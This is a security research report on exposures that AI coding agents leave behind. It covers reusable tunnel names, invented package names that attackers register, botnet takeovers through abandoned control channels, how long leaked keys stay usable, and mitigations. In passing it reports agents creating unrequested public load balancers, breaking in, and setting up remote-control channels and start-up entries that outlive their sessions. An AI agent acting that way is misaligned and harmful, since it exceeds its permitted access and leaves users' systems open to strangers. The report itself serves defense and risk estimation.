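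Traffic to an old name can come from scanners as well as forgotten programs. The storage name "accountname" received about 54,000 requests in four weeks, mostly from scanners guessing at folders and password files. But more than 1,000 requests came from Microsoft's own network and tried to fetch Word documents with an access token. The researchers never found out what was sending these requests, and chose not to test it by replying with a malicious document.

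The same problem can affect whole domains. The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026) concerns a domain that once delivered files for other websites. Whoever registers such a domain can control what those websites load from it.

Tunnels could leave this kind of opening too. Suppose an agent gives a payment company a tunnel's address so the company can send test notifications to a program on a laptop. The agent closes the tunnel when it finishes, but the company keeps sending notifications. If the broker later gives the same name to someone else, that person receives them.

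The risk of hijacking depends mainly on who chooses the name. Cloudflare assigns quick-tunnel names at random, so a stranger can't request a particular one and is extremely unlikely to get it by chance. A tunnel broker that lets users choose names and frees them afterwards would create the same conditions for hijacking as Azure. This too is inference, since none of these studies looked at hijacked tunnel names.

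### Packages that never existed

Agents can also use names that nobody has ever registered. Programmers often install ready-made packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and AI models sometimes invent plausible package names. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an outsider can register an invented name, upload malware and wait for somebody to install it.

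In April 2026, Churilov (2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) gave nearly 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

| Model | Invented share of Python packages | Invented share of JavaScript packages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
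| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

Commercial models averaged 5.2% in a 2024 study that used the same requests, so they have improved only slightly. Open models averaged 21.7% then, but DeepSeek's open model is now about as accurate as the others. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one could reach users of several AI companies at once, although registry rules block some of the names.

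Strangers seldom registered the package names that models invented. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when a model suggested them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later, after a median wait of around three months. One of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the invented names (at most about 1%) became malicious.

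Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. Outsiders registered one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group, so publication did not noticeably attract attackers. A moderate effect is still possible, because the comparison was small and could have detected only a jump from about 1% to more than 10%.

Older malware is clearer evidence of abuse. The models still recommended at least 23 packages that had once contained malware, which the registries had since removed.

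These rates come from models that answered a single request without using tools. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one, so most invented package names should do no harm. But if a stranger has registered the name, the agent gets no error and has no obvious reason to stop.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used 300 requests, some designed to provoke mistakes, to test small models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the wrong package names the models produced already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones.

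## Botnet and backdoor takeovers: when one intruder's access is used by another

An agent may set up a remote-control channel for its own work, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they sent commands through a public dataset. It may also create an account to log in again later. A stranger could in principle take over either. The best evidence on this comes from botnets, where researchers, police, spies and rival criminals have all taken over machines that someone else had broken into.

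Some of these takeovers cost less than $10. They show what can happen to a forgotten account with a weak password, but they are much weaker evidence of how often attackers would bother to take over a channel that one agent built for one task.

A compromised machine usually starts the connection with its controller, as a tunnel program does with its broker. The malware therefore has to contain the controller's address or a way of working it out. Anyone who gains control of that address can take over the machine, unless the malware checks who is answering. A stranger can also break in without the controller, through the same security hole the first intruder used.

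### Three takeovers by researchers

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers took control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how a security company bought domains that abandoned backdoors still contacted. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how researchers acquired the IP address that had once controlled a worm, a self-spreading program.

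| Takeover | Cost | What contacted the researchers | Time held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig, 2009 | $5 to $10 a year for each domain | 182,800 computers | 10 days | The criminals changed the malware |
| Web backdoors, reported in 2025 | About $20 for each of more than 40 domains | Over 4,000 hacked websites | Not reported | watchTowr gave the domains to a non-profit security group |
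| PlugX, 2023 | $7 for the IP address | 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day | At least six months | Police used the channel to delete the malware |

### Torpig's predictable names

Authorities can easily shut down a single control domain, so Torpig's makers had each infected computer calculate new ones:

1. The computer turned the current week and year into a name, and tried it with .com, then .net, then .biz.
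2. If none of these worked, it calculated another name from the day's date and tried the same three endings.
3. If those failed too, it tried a few fixed domains from its settings file.
4. It accepted the first server that gave a valid reply, and uploaded newly stolen data there every 20 minutes.

Every infected computer produced the same list of domain names, and so could anyone who had studied the code. The criminals had not registered the .com and .net names for the coming weeks, so the researchers bought them for the three weeks starting January 25, 2009. The criminals already owned the .biz names, but those came later in the list, and the computers did not try them as long as the researchers' server replied correctly. More than three-quarters of the computers the researchers saw had connected within the first 48 hours.

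*Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up article, reports 8,310 stolen financial logins from 410 institutions. These logins and the stolen card numbers could have earned the criminals between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The researchers only acknowledged each upload, but someone less scrupulous could have sent the computers new settings, for example to show victims different fake bank pages.

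The researchers had paid for domain names until February 15 but lost control of the botnet on February 4. Torpig had reached its victims through Mebroot, another malicious program with a much better protected control channel. The criminals still had access to the infected computers through Mebroot, so they regained control by sending out a version of Torpig that calculated different domain names. By November 2009, about 50,000 infected computers were online at any one time, roughly as many as during the takeover.

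### Backdoors inside backdoors

After breaking into a website, attackers often plant a web shell, a hidden page that lets them run commands through a browser. Many download a free one, and the developers have often hidden code in these free shells that reports each new installation to them. They can then use websites that other attackers broke into.

watchTowr collected as many web shells as it could find, extracted the domains they contacted and bought those that nobody owned any more. The Hacker News (2025) describes the result as the hijacking of 4,000 backdoors, but this somewhat overstates what watchTowr had. More than 3,900 of the hacked websites came from a single web shell that loads an image from one of the purchased domains. When an attacker opens the web shell, the browser requests the image and usually reveals which website it was on. Older browsers also revealed the exact page.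 A stranger who knew only the website would still have to find the page and get past any password.

Another web shell sent its exact address and its password, unencrypted, to a domain that watchTowr now owned. The c99shell web shell has a flaw that lets any visitor replace the attacker's username and password with their own. The hacked websites included Nigeria's Federal High Court site and sites belonging to the Chinese and Bangladeshi governments. watchTowr only logged the requests and never tried to enter any of the websites.

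The attackers had copied a tool without reading all of it, and a coding agent can make the same mistake. If an agent sets up remote access with a script from the internet, the script may report to a domain that the script's author controls or has abandoned. The agent's password then gives little protection, because the script can send the password along with the machine's address.

### Channels that accept anyone's commands

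PlugX is a remote-control program that has been in use for more than 15 years. Aimé and Meslay studied a version from 2020 that spreads on USB sticks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop this version.

The infected computers contacted a fixed IP address. On September 21, 2023, Aimé and Meslay of the security company Sekoia found that nothing at the address was responding. They obtained the address, set up a server there and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

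Requests came from more than 2.5 million IP addresses over six months, but the number of infected computers was probably far smaller, because home connections often change address. Torpig's 182,800 computers, for example, used about 1.25 million addresses in ten days. The daily count of 90,000 to 100,000 is a better estimate, and Aimé and Meslay call PlugX a small botnet.

PlugX encrypts its commands, but anyone can extract one part of the key from the malware, and the server supplies the other part. Whoever runs the server can therefore write commands that every infected computer accepts. A single reply was enough to make PlugX delete itself. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who owned the server's address, or could intercept traffic to it, could have sent any other command just as easily.

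The FBI obtained nine warrants to use the deletion command and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States by January 3, 2025. Outside the United States, the clean-up sent 59,475 deletion payloads to 5,539 IP addresses in ten countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. The simple deletion command leaves the worm on USB sticks, which can reinfect a cleaned computer.

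A stranger who takes over a control address gains much less if the malware checks that commands come from its real operator. The Conficker worm did this, so researchers who took over some of its domains could watch infected computers connect but couldn't send them valid commands. Newer versions of Conficker also generated 50,000 domain names a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying them all would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

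SSH already provides a similar check, as long as the agent leaves its default protections on. Suppose an agent configures a laptop to open a reverse SSH tunnel to a rented server whenever it starts. The developer later cancels the server, and its IP address goes to another customer. SSH stores the key of each server it has used and by default refuses to connect if the key changes, so the laptop will not open a tunnel to the new customer's server.

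But scripts sometimes configure SSH to accept any key and forget the ones it has seen, to avoid an interruption. With those settings, the laptop would try to log in to the stranger's server. If the stranger had configured the server to accept the login, the tunnel would open and connect the server to the laptop. A particular stranger would usually need luck to be assigned this address. The $7 purchase shows that some addresses are easier to obtain, and Aimé and Meslay write that the same method has worked in other cases.

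### Getting in through the same door

An attacker doesn't need luck to get into a hidden account with a guessable password. Mirai, a family of malware that appeared in 2016, spread to cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and 600,000 at its peak. It tried ten username and password pairs on each device, from a list of only 62.

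After infecting a device, Mirai shut down its remote-login programs and killed any competing malware. This kept rivals out until somebody restarted the device, which removed Mirai and restored the open login with the same password.

Rival botnets multiplied after somebody published Mirai's source code on September 30, 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the control domains of the new versions to 33 separate groups of infrastructure. The versions they collected contained 371 different passwords in total.

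Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* tracked how versions of Mirai competed for devices, using 7,500 decoys that recorded 300 million attempts to break in. Because of a flaw in Mirai's random number generator, a single packet was enough to calculate when the device that sent it had been infected. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, reports that 39 versions competed for about 200,000 devices. One version often replaced another, either by infecting a device after it restarted or by forcing the current version out.

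By then, Mirai could no longer sustain itself. Infected devices did not infect enough others to replace those that dropped out, and the botnets would have disappeared if their operators had not kept infecting devices from other machines. Attackers kept using the same weakness, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes factory passwords as still widely exploited.

Darktrace's *From Dormant to Dangerous* describes a similar case involving P2PInfect, a worm that enters open Redis databases, which an agent might run. The worm adds its own SSH key to the server and then blocks new connections to the database. An owner who later checks the database from outside may find it closed and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

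The SSH decoys that Unit 42 ran in 2021 averaged 26 break-ins a day, but Unit 42 reset each decoy after every break-in. On a real server, the first intruder might lock out later ones, so it is hard to say how many would share one forgotten server.

### Spies and criminals

In the Torpig, PlugX and web shell cases, the people who took control meant no harm. The clearest hostile example involves Turla, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, which reused a criminal malware family from the 2010s called Andromeda. According to CyberScoop, somebody plugged a USB stick infected with a 2013 version of Andromeda into a Ukrainian computer in December 2021. The malware contacted control domains that Turla had re-registered after they expired.

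Computer Weekly reports that Turla collected basic information about the victims whose computers contacted it, then chose some of them for a second program that examined the computer and a third that stole documents. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates this second stage to August and September 2022. It describes the methods only as consistent with Turla's earlier operations, so the attribution is only probable.

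SecurityWeek reports that the hackers used at least three such domains, and Jaspen's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* (2023) reports that hundreds of Andromeda infections contacted them. That is far fewer than in the Torpig case, but a spy may want only one computer in a particular ministry, and using somebody else's old malware also helps hide who is responsible.

The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that split off from another called Aisuru in August 2025, built on access that businesses had set up. Residential proxy networks route customers' traffic through ordinary homes so that it appears to come from there, and Kimwolf's operators worked out how to use these networks to reach other devices inside the same homes. CyberScoop cites an estimate by the security company Synthient that they took over more than two million unofficial Android TV devices. Another botnet,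 JackSkid, also looked for systems on internal networks, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

Those devices were behind home routers, which should have protected them from strangers. A program that relays outside traffic into a home or office network can remove that protection for every device on it. A tunnel to one dashboard gives much narrower access than a residential proxy, but an agent that sets up a general-purpose proxy to reach several machines creates the same kind of opening.

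The later fight over Kimwolf was mostly between its operators and the authorities. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the network company Lumen cut off traffic to the two botnets' command servers. Takedowns of control domains disrupted Kimwolf twice in December 2025, and police in several countries seized more of its infrastructure in March 2026. Unit 42 has since analysed a new version with several backup ways to find its controller, so losing a domain no longer stops it. CyberScoop reports that either the old operators or a newcomer using the name could have built the new version.

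Kimwolf is therefore weak evidence that criminals seize each other's command channels. Competition for infected devices is better documented. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* notes that modern botnets remove rivals from the devices they infect.

Nobody can work out from these cases how many takeovers are hostile, because researchers publish theirs while spies and criminals hide theirs. But several control channels stayed unclaimed for a surprisingly long time. One web shell in watchTowr's collection has "06.2008" in its name, and its domain was available some 16 years later, though somebody else may have owned it in between. watchTowr bought more than 40 such domains at the ordinary price, which it probably couldn't have done if criminals routinely looked for them.

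### Whether agent-built channels are similar

Agents can make the same mistakes as malware authors. An agent that needs to control a second machine may write a small script that fetches commands from a web address and runs whatever it receives, which is about as secure as the PlugX malware. If the agent also adds a start-up entry, the script can keep requesting commands long after the developer has cancelled the server that sent them and forgotten the project.

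An attacker gains far less by taking over a control channel that one agent scripted for one laptop than by taking over a botnet's. If a skilled person needs 40 hours to work out how a control channel operates, that effort would yield about 4,600 computers per hour with the Torpig botnet, but only one laptop in total with the agent's script.

A stranger would also struggle to learn that the channel exists. Researchers could study Torpig and PlugX because copies of the malware were on thousands of computers, but an agent's script may exist only on the developer's machine, unless the agent commits it to a public repository.

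Somebody could still get the old address by chance. If the script called it once a minute, the new owner would receive 1,440 requests a day from the same source. An average IP address received about 4,800 probes a day in 2024, so the script would account for nearly a quarter of the unsolicited traffic. A curious owner would notice this, but most people who rent a server never look at its incoming traffic.

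Attackers also buy expired domains. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that buyers registered about 65,000 previously used domains a day in the first half of 2026. The attackers among them want domains with a long and respectable history, which a domain that an agent's user bought for a short test lacks. Attackers who hijack the abandoned subdomains of well-known organisations have a similar aim.

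Many agent-built channels don't depend on an address that a stranger could acquire. The tunnels on the Mac that Elastic examined ran through Cloudflare and localhost.run, so a stranger could take them over this way only if one of those companies lost its domain. Changing the commands in the dataset that OpenAI's agents used required a suitable key. An agent that uses an established service usually gets that service's login checks, which makes it safer than one that writes its own.

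An intruder can take over an account without knowing that an agent created it. If an agent creates a user called "test" with the password "test" on a public server, password-guessing bots will find it the same way they find any other weak account. The evidence from the Mirai botnet applies most directly to accounts that anyone on the internet can try to log in to.

The comparison with botnets would be much closer if many agents set up remote access in the same way. This is plausible because thousands of people give similar tasks to the same few models. Five models from four companies produced the same 104 names of nonexistent packages, and they might also choose the same port, username and password for remote access. A popular add-on could have a similar effect if every copy fetched instructions from one domain. If the add-on's author let that domain expire, whoever bought it could reach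 every agent that still used the add-on, much as watchTowr reached the web shells.

AI could also make one-off channels worth attacking. If a model can work out an unfamiliar script for a few dollars, replacing the 40 hours of skilled work, even a single server may be worth the effort, especially if it holds a key like the one that gave METR's attacker $600,000 worth of AI use.

Researchers could test how uniform agents' work is without attacking anyone by asking several agents to set up remote access to a test machine a few hundred times, varying the wording of the request. They would record how often the agents chose the same password, port or outside service, and how often the machine checked who was sending it commands. If a few passwords covered most of the accounts, an attacker could get into them with a short list like Mirai's.

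## How long exposures stay open, and an estimate of the risk

The harm from an exposure depends on whether outsiders exploit it before the owner closes it. Outsiders can often do so within minutes or hours, but most owners take much longer to close an exposure, and many leaked keys still work years later.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose outsiders are equally likely to exploit an exposure in every hour it stays open. If r is the rate per hour, the chance that somebody exploits it within T hours is 1 − e^(−rT). For example, an exposure with a 94% chance of going unexploited for one hour has a 94% × 94% ≈ 88% chance of going unexploited for two.

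In Unit 42's 2021 decoy experiment, attackers got into 80% of the decoys within 24 hours, so e^(−24r) = 0.2 and r is about 0.067 per hour. The middle column below uses this rate. The last column uses a separate rate for each of the four services, based on its average time to first compromise, and averages the results.

| Time open | Chance with one rate | Chance with four rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | 12% |
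| 8 hours | 42% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 82% |
| 1 week | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The columns differ because attackers broke into some kinds of decoy faster than others. They broke into SSH servers quickly and Samba file servers slowly, so by the four-rate calculation about three-quarters of the decoys still intact after a day would be Samba servers. A single rate fitted to all the decoys therefore understates the risk in the first hours and overstates it later.

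Agents leave open a far wider range of things than the four kinds of server Unit 42 tested. Unit 42 also deliberately used weak passwords such as "admin", so the rate of 0.067 per hour applies only to weakly protected services on public addresses. If half of all exposures had passwords that nobody could guess, the chance of exploitation across the whole group would be about 3% after an hour and 21% after eight, and would never rise above 50%.

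The rate for a single exposure can also change over time. A key committed to GitHub is fairly safe for about five minutes, until the public feed lists the commit, and then the risk rises sharply. The 2021 rate may be too low for some services now that attackers use AI, although the decoy experiments show no clear speed-up overall.

Exposures also vary in how long they stay open. If they close at random at a constant rate c, the chance that one is exploited before it closes is r/(r + c). For exposures that last eight hours on average, that chance is 35%, compared with 42% if every one lasted exactly eight hours.

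### How long leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in earlier years. It reported that 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. The 2025 secrets had been public for only about six months on average. This suggests that owners who revoke a key mostly do so within the first year, and that few of the remaining keys stop working later.

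These percentages are too high for leaked keys in general, because they leave out any key revoked before GitGuardian could confirm it. Keys that a provider cancels automatically within minutes would be missing, for example.

Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and reported them to users and providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked, and 63.7% of developers had not attempted a fix. AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites, which Truffle Security credits to GitHub's partner programme.

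AWS keys can stay valid for years. In August 2026 Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 leaked keys, and 88% still worked. Among the working keys whose age it could read, the median was five years, measured from the key's creation rather than the leak. A sample of working keys also contains few that owners replaced quickly.

eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) points out that the research doesn't establish that attackers used any of these working keys. Many of the keys open accounts with little in them. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median spending in July was three cents. A thief who runs up a large bill gives the owner a reason to revoke the key, so the keys that survive for years are probably the ones that attackers found least useful.

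Keys in live web pages also stay public for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* traced keys that still worked in September 2025 through older copies of the same pages and found that they had been exposed for 12 months on average. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month.

GitGuardian says exposed keys stay open because of the work involved in replacing them. A key may be in build systems, container images and several repositories, and many teams do nothing for fear of breaking something. A key that an agent uses for a single task should be easier to replace, at least until other programs depend on it.

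### How long services stay open

The best evidence on open services concerns Ollama model servers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every IPv4 address for these servers once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found servers at 152,137 addresses. Half of the addresses appeared on no more than about five days, including about 26% that appeared on a single day, while 10% appeared on 90 days or more.

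Based on these figures, the few addresses that were open for at least 90 days account for at least two-fifths of the total exposure, measured in days on which the researchers saw an open server. An attacker who scans on a random day is therefore much more likely to find one of these long-lived servers than their share of addresses suggests.

A daily scan misses most servers that are open for only an hour, so the true median is probably lower than five days. The scan also counts a server twice if it moves to a new address. But five days is far longer than the five hours it took for the first malicious request to reach a set of decoy model servers in October 2026.

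Owners rarely seem to repair these servers. For five known software flaws, Xu and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded by the end of the study, while between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Most exposures of this kind probably end because somebody shuts down the server for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

The closest comparison for tunnels may be leaked private web links. In *The Silent Spill* (2026), 38% of 2,000 such links still opened without a login after 75 days. Tunnels probably close sooner, since most of the ngrok sites that responded in the 2022 study of tunnel brokers lasted less than two days.

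### How soon owners notice what they did not request

Evidence on unrequested cloud resources is limited. OpenAI blocked its agents from creating additional public load balancers a day after the first ones appeared, but it was already investigating a break-in. Anthropic took months to discover some of its agents' break-ins.

Many small customers have no automatic warning. Truffle Security could read the budget settings of 2,754 AWS accounts behind leaked keys, and only 9.5% had any spending alert. People who leak keys may be less careful than other customers, so the share is probably higher across AWS as a whole. Without an alert, the owner may first learn about a forgotten server from the monthly bill, where a test server that costs a few dollars could easily go unnoticed.

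### Whether warnings from outsiders help

Security researchers can warn the owner of an exposure they find, but the results vary widely. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a trial in which researchers warned website operators about security problems. Within a month, 65.2% of those who received a plain letter had fixed everything, compared with 4.3% of those who received no warning. Most fixes came within two weeks. Describing how an attack could work lowered the letters' success rate to 51.1%.

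Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, found no such benefit. They assessed 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026 and emailed reports to some of them. By November, 52% of the serious problems were gone at organisations that received a report, and 54% at those that did not.

The two results are compatible. Vallet and Monnier checked only once, after eight months, by which time many problems had gone away without a warning. Their emails could have brought some fixes forward by months without changing the final total. The groups were also small (44 and 35 problems), and some of the "fixed" problems may have been expired scan records.

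Warning owners by bulk email often does little. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reported a 3.3% success rate after two weeks for 111,951 messages about faulty mail settings. Owners might respond better to a warning about an open database, which may seem more urgent.

Warnings about keys have had more effect, but owners often remove a key from their website without disabling it. *Keys on Doormats* tried several email addresses at each website, and 58% of the emails bounced. Within two weeks the number of exposed keys fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Six months later more of the keys had stopped working, but many had reappeared on the websites, probably by accident.

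Warnings work better when they reach somebody who can close the exposure directly. In research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys for website certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then went to the issuing authorities, which revoked all the affected certificates. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes warnings, sent through intermediaries, about a setting that lets strangers change DNS records. These led to fixes on 54% of the name servers but 98% of the domains, presumably because a few servers handled most of the domains.

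Hosting companies are less willing to step in. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on interviews with 24 of them, found that most are easy to reach and used to such warnings. But they consider flaws in a customer's code to be the customer's responsibility, and they have little financial reason to help.

Developers may be especially likely to ignore a warning about something an agent opened. If they don't know that the agent started a tunnel, an email about an unfamiliar web address looks like a mistake or a scam.

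### Four kinds of exposure compared

| Exposure | Time to discovery | Time to exploitation | Typical exposure time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working key in a public GitHub repository | Minutes | Minutes in several tests | Often years, unless someone revokes the key | Strong for discovery, fair for harm |
| Open database on a public address | Probably under an hour on a common port | 8.5 hours on average for Postgres with a guessable password | Unknown; about five days for open Ollama servers | Fair |
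| Tunnel with a random name | Often never, if nobody posts the address | Unknown | Under two days for most ngrok sites that responded | Weak |
| Dangling record | Unknown; a daily search is possible | Unknown; at most about four months in one case | Unknown; over a third of hijacks lasted more than 65 days | Strong that hijacks happen, weak on their speed |

The key is the most urgent of the four, because strangers find it quickly and it keeps working after the agent deletes the file. The tunnel is probably the least urgent if it closes when the session ends. But the tunnel could become as dangerous as the open database if its address is posted publicly and the service behind it has no login.

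### What the total depends on

The number of harmful exposures depends on how many agent sessions leave something open, and nobody has measured this share. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, and one exposure in ten is as easy to find and enter as Unit 42's decoys. Suppose also that the other nine are safe. Using the rate of 0.067 per hour, outsiders would exploit this many:

| Sessions that leave something open | Exposures | Exploited if closed after 1 hour | Exploited if closed after 8 hours | Exploited if closed after a week |
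|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6 | 42 | 100 |

If each exposure lasted eight hours, the company would probably have no break-ins at the lowest share and about 42 at the highest. The figure of one in ten exposures being easy to enter is also a guess, and doubling it would double every result.

The earlier estimate from public commits, that about one session in 1,750 leaks a working key, falls between the top two rows. It also rests on guesses, and it concerns keys leaked on GitHub, which strangers use much faster than this model assumes.

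The company can shorten exposures without knowing the share. Closing each exposure after an hour instead of a week prevents about 94% of the break-ins in every row.

### Measures that shorten exposures

No experiment has compared agents with and without the measures below, so the argument for each is based on how it works and on evidence from related incidents.

Temporary AWS credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to Splunk. Attackers can find and use a key leaked on GitHub in less than 15 minutes, but a temporary key is useless to someone who finds it in an old dataset a year later. Expiry doesn't help if the agent also holds a permanent key that can create new temporary ones, because a thief could use that key instead.

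Permanent keys need to be revoked quickly. Help Net Security reports that Clutch released a free tool that disables a key as soon as AWS flags it as compromised. The tool has to wait for AWS's detection, which is sometimes slow.

If a tunnel requires a login at the broker, strangers who find the address can't get in, even if the agent's own code has a fault like the one that disabled the login on METR's dashboard. Few people in the 2022 study used this protection.

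A tunnel depends on an outbound connection to a broker, so a firewall that blocks the broker prevents the tunnel. An agent could still tunnel through an unfamiliar SSH server, so a list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Neither list stops an agent from committing a key to GitHub or exposing a database in a cloud account, because the agent needs to reach those services for its work.

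Logging each tunnel, account, server and DNS record when the agent creates it would be much easier than tracing them afterwards, and whoever cleans up would know what to remove. AWS advises customers to check regularly who owns each long-term key and when it was last used or replaced, but doing this afterwards is slow. GitHub, for example, took nine months to deal with more than 20,000 alerts about secrets in its own repositories. The log should come from the cloud account or the operating system, since an agent's own summary could leave something out.

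**Removal when the session ends.** Running the agent in a temporary environment and deleting it afterwards closes every tunnel and server inside. It doesn't remove cloud resources or DNS records that the agent created elsewhere, or revoke keys that the agent published. Ending the session without deleting the environment can leave tunnels open too, as the start-up entries would have done on the Mac that Elastic examined.

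Cloud companies could also help by offering safer default settings. Ten providers hosted 47% of the exposure that Xu and colleagues recorded, so changes at a few companies could reach many owners who would never read a warning.

### Whether the measures slow useful work

Some of these measures disrupt the agent's work. A credential may expire during a long job, and a strict firewall may block a package the agent needs. Developers already switch off approval prompts to save time, and they would probably bypass a firewall that interrupted them every few minutes.

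How much a safeguard burdens developers depends heavily on whether a person has to make a decision. An approval prompt interrupts the developer even when the command is harmless, whereas automatic clean-up happens after the work is done. A tunnel can close after an hour unless the developer asks for longer. A system can renew a temporary credential during a long job and stop renewing it when the job ends.

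Closing an exposure early is also usually less disruptive than closing it late. Revoking a five-year-old key might break a company's website, but probably only one program depends on a key that an agent created ten minutes ago.

Strict firewalls are the hardest of these measures to justify for every agent. They make sense for an agent that holds production credentials or customer data. For a prototype on a laptop with invented data, a tunnel that closes automatically and a key with a small spending limit may be enough.
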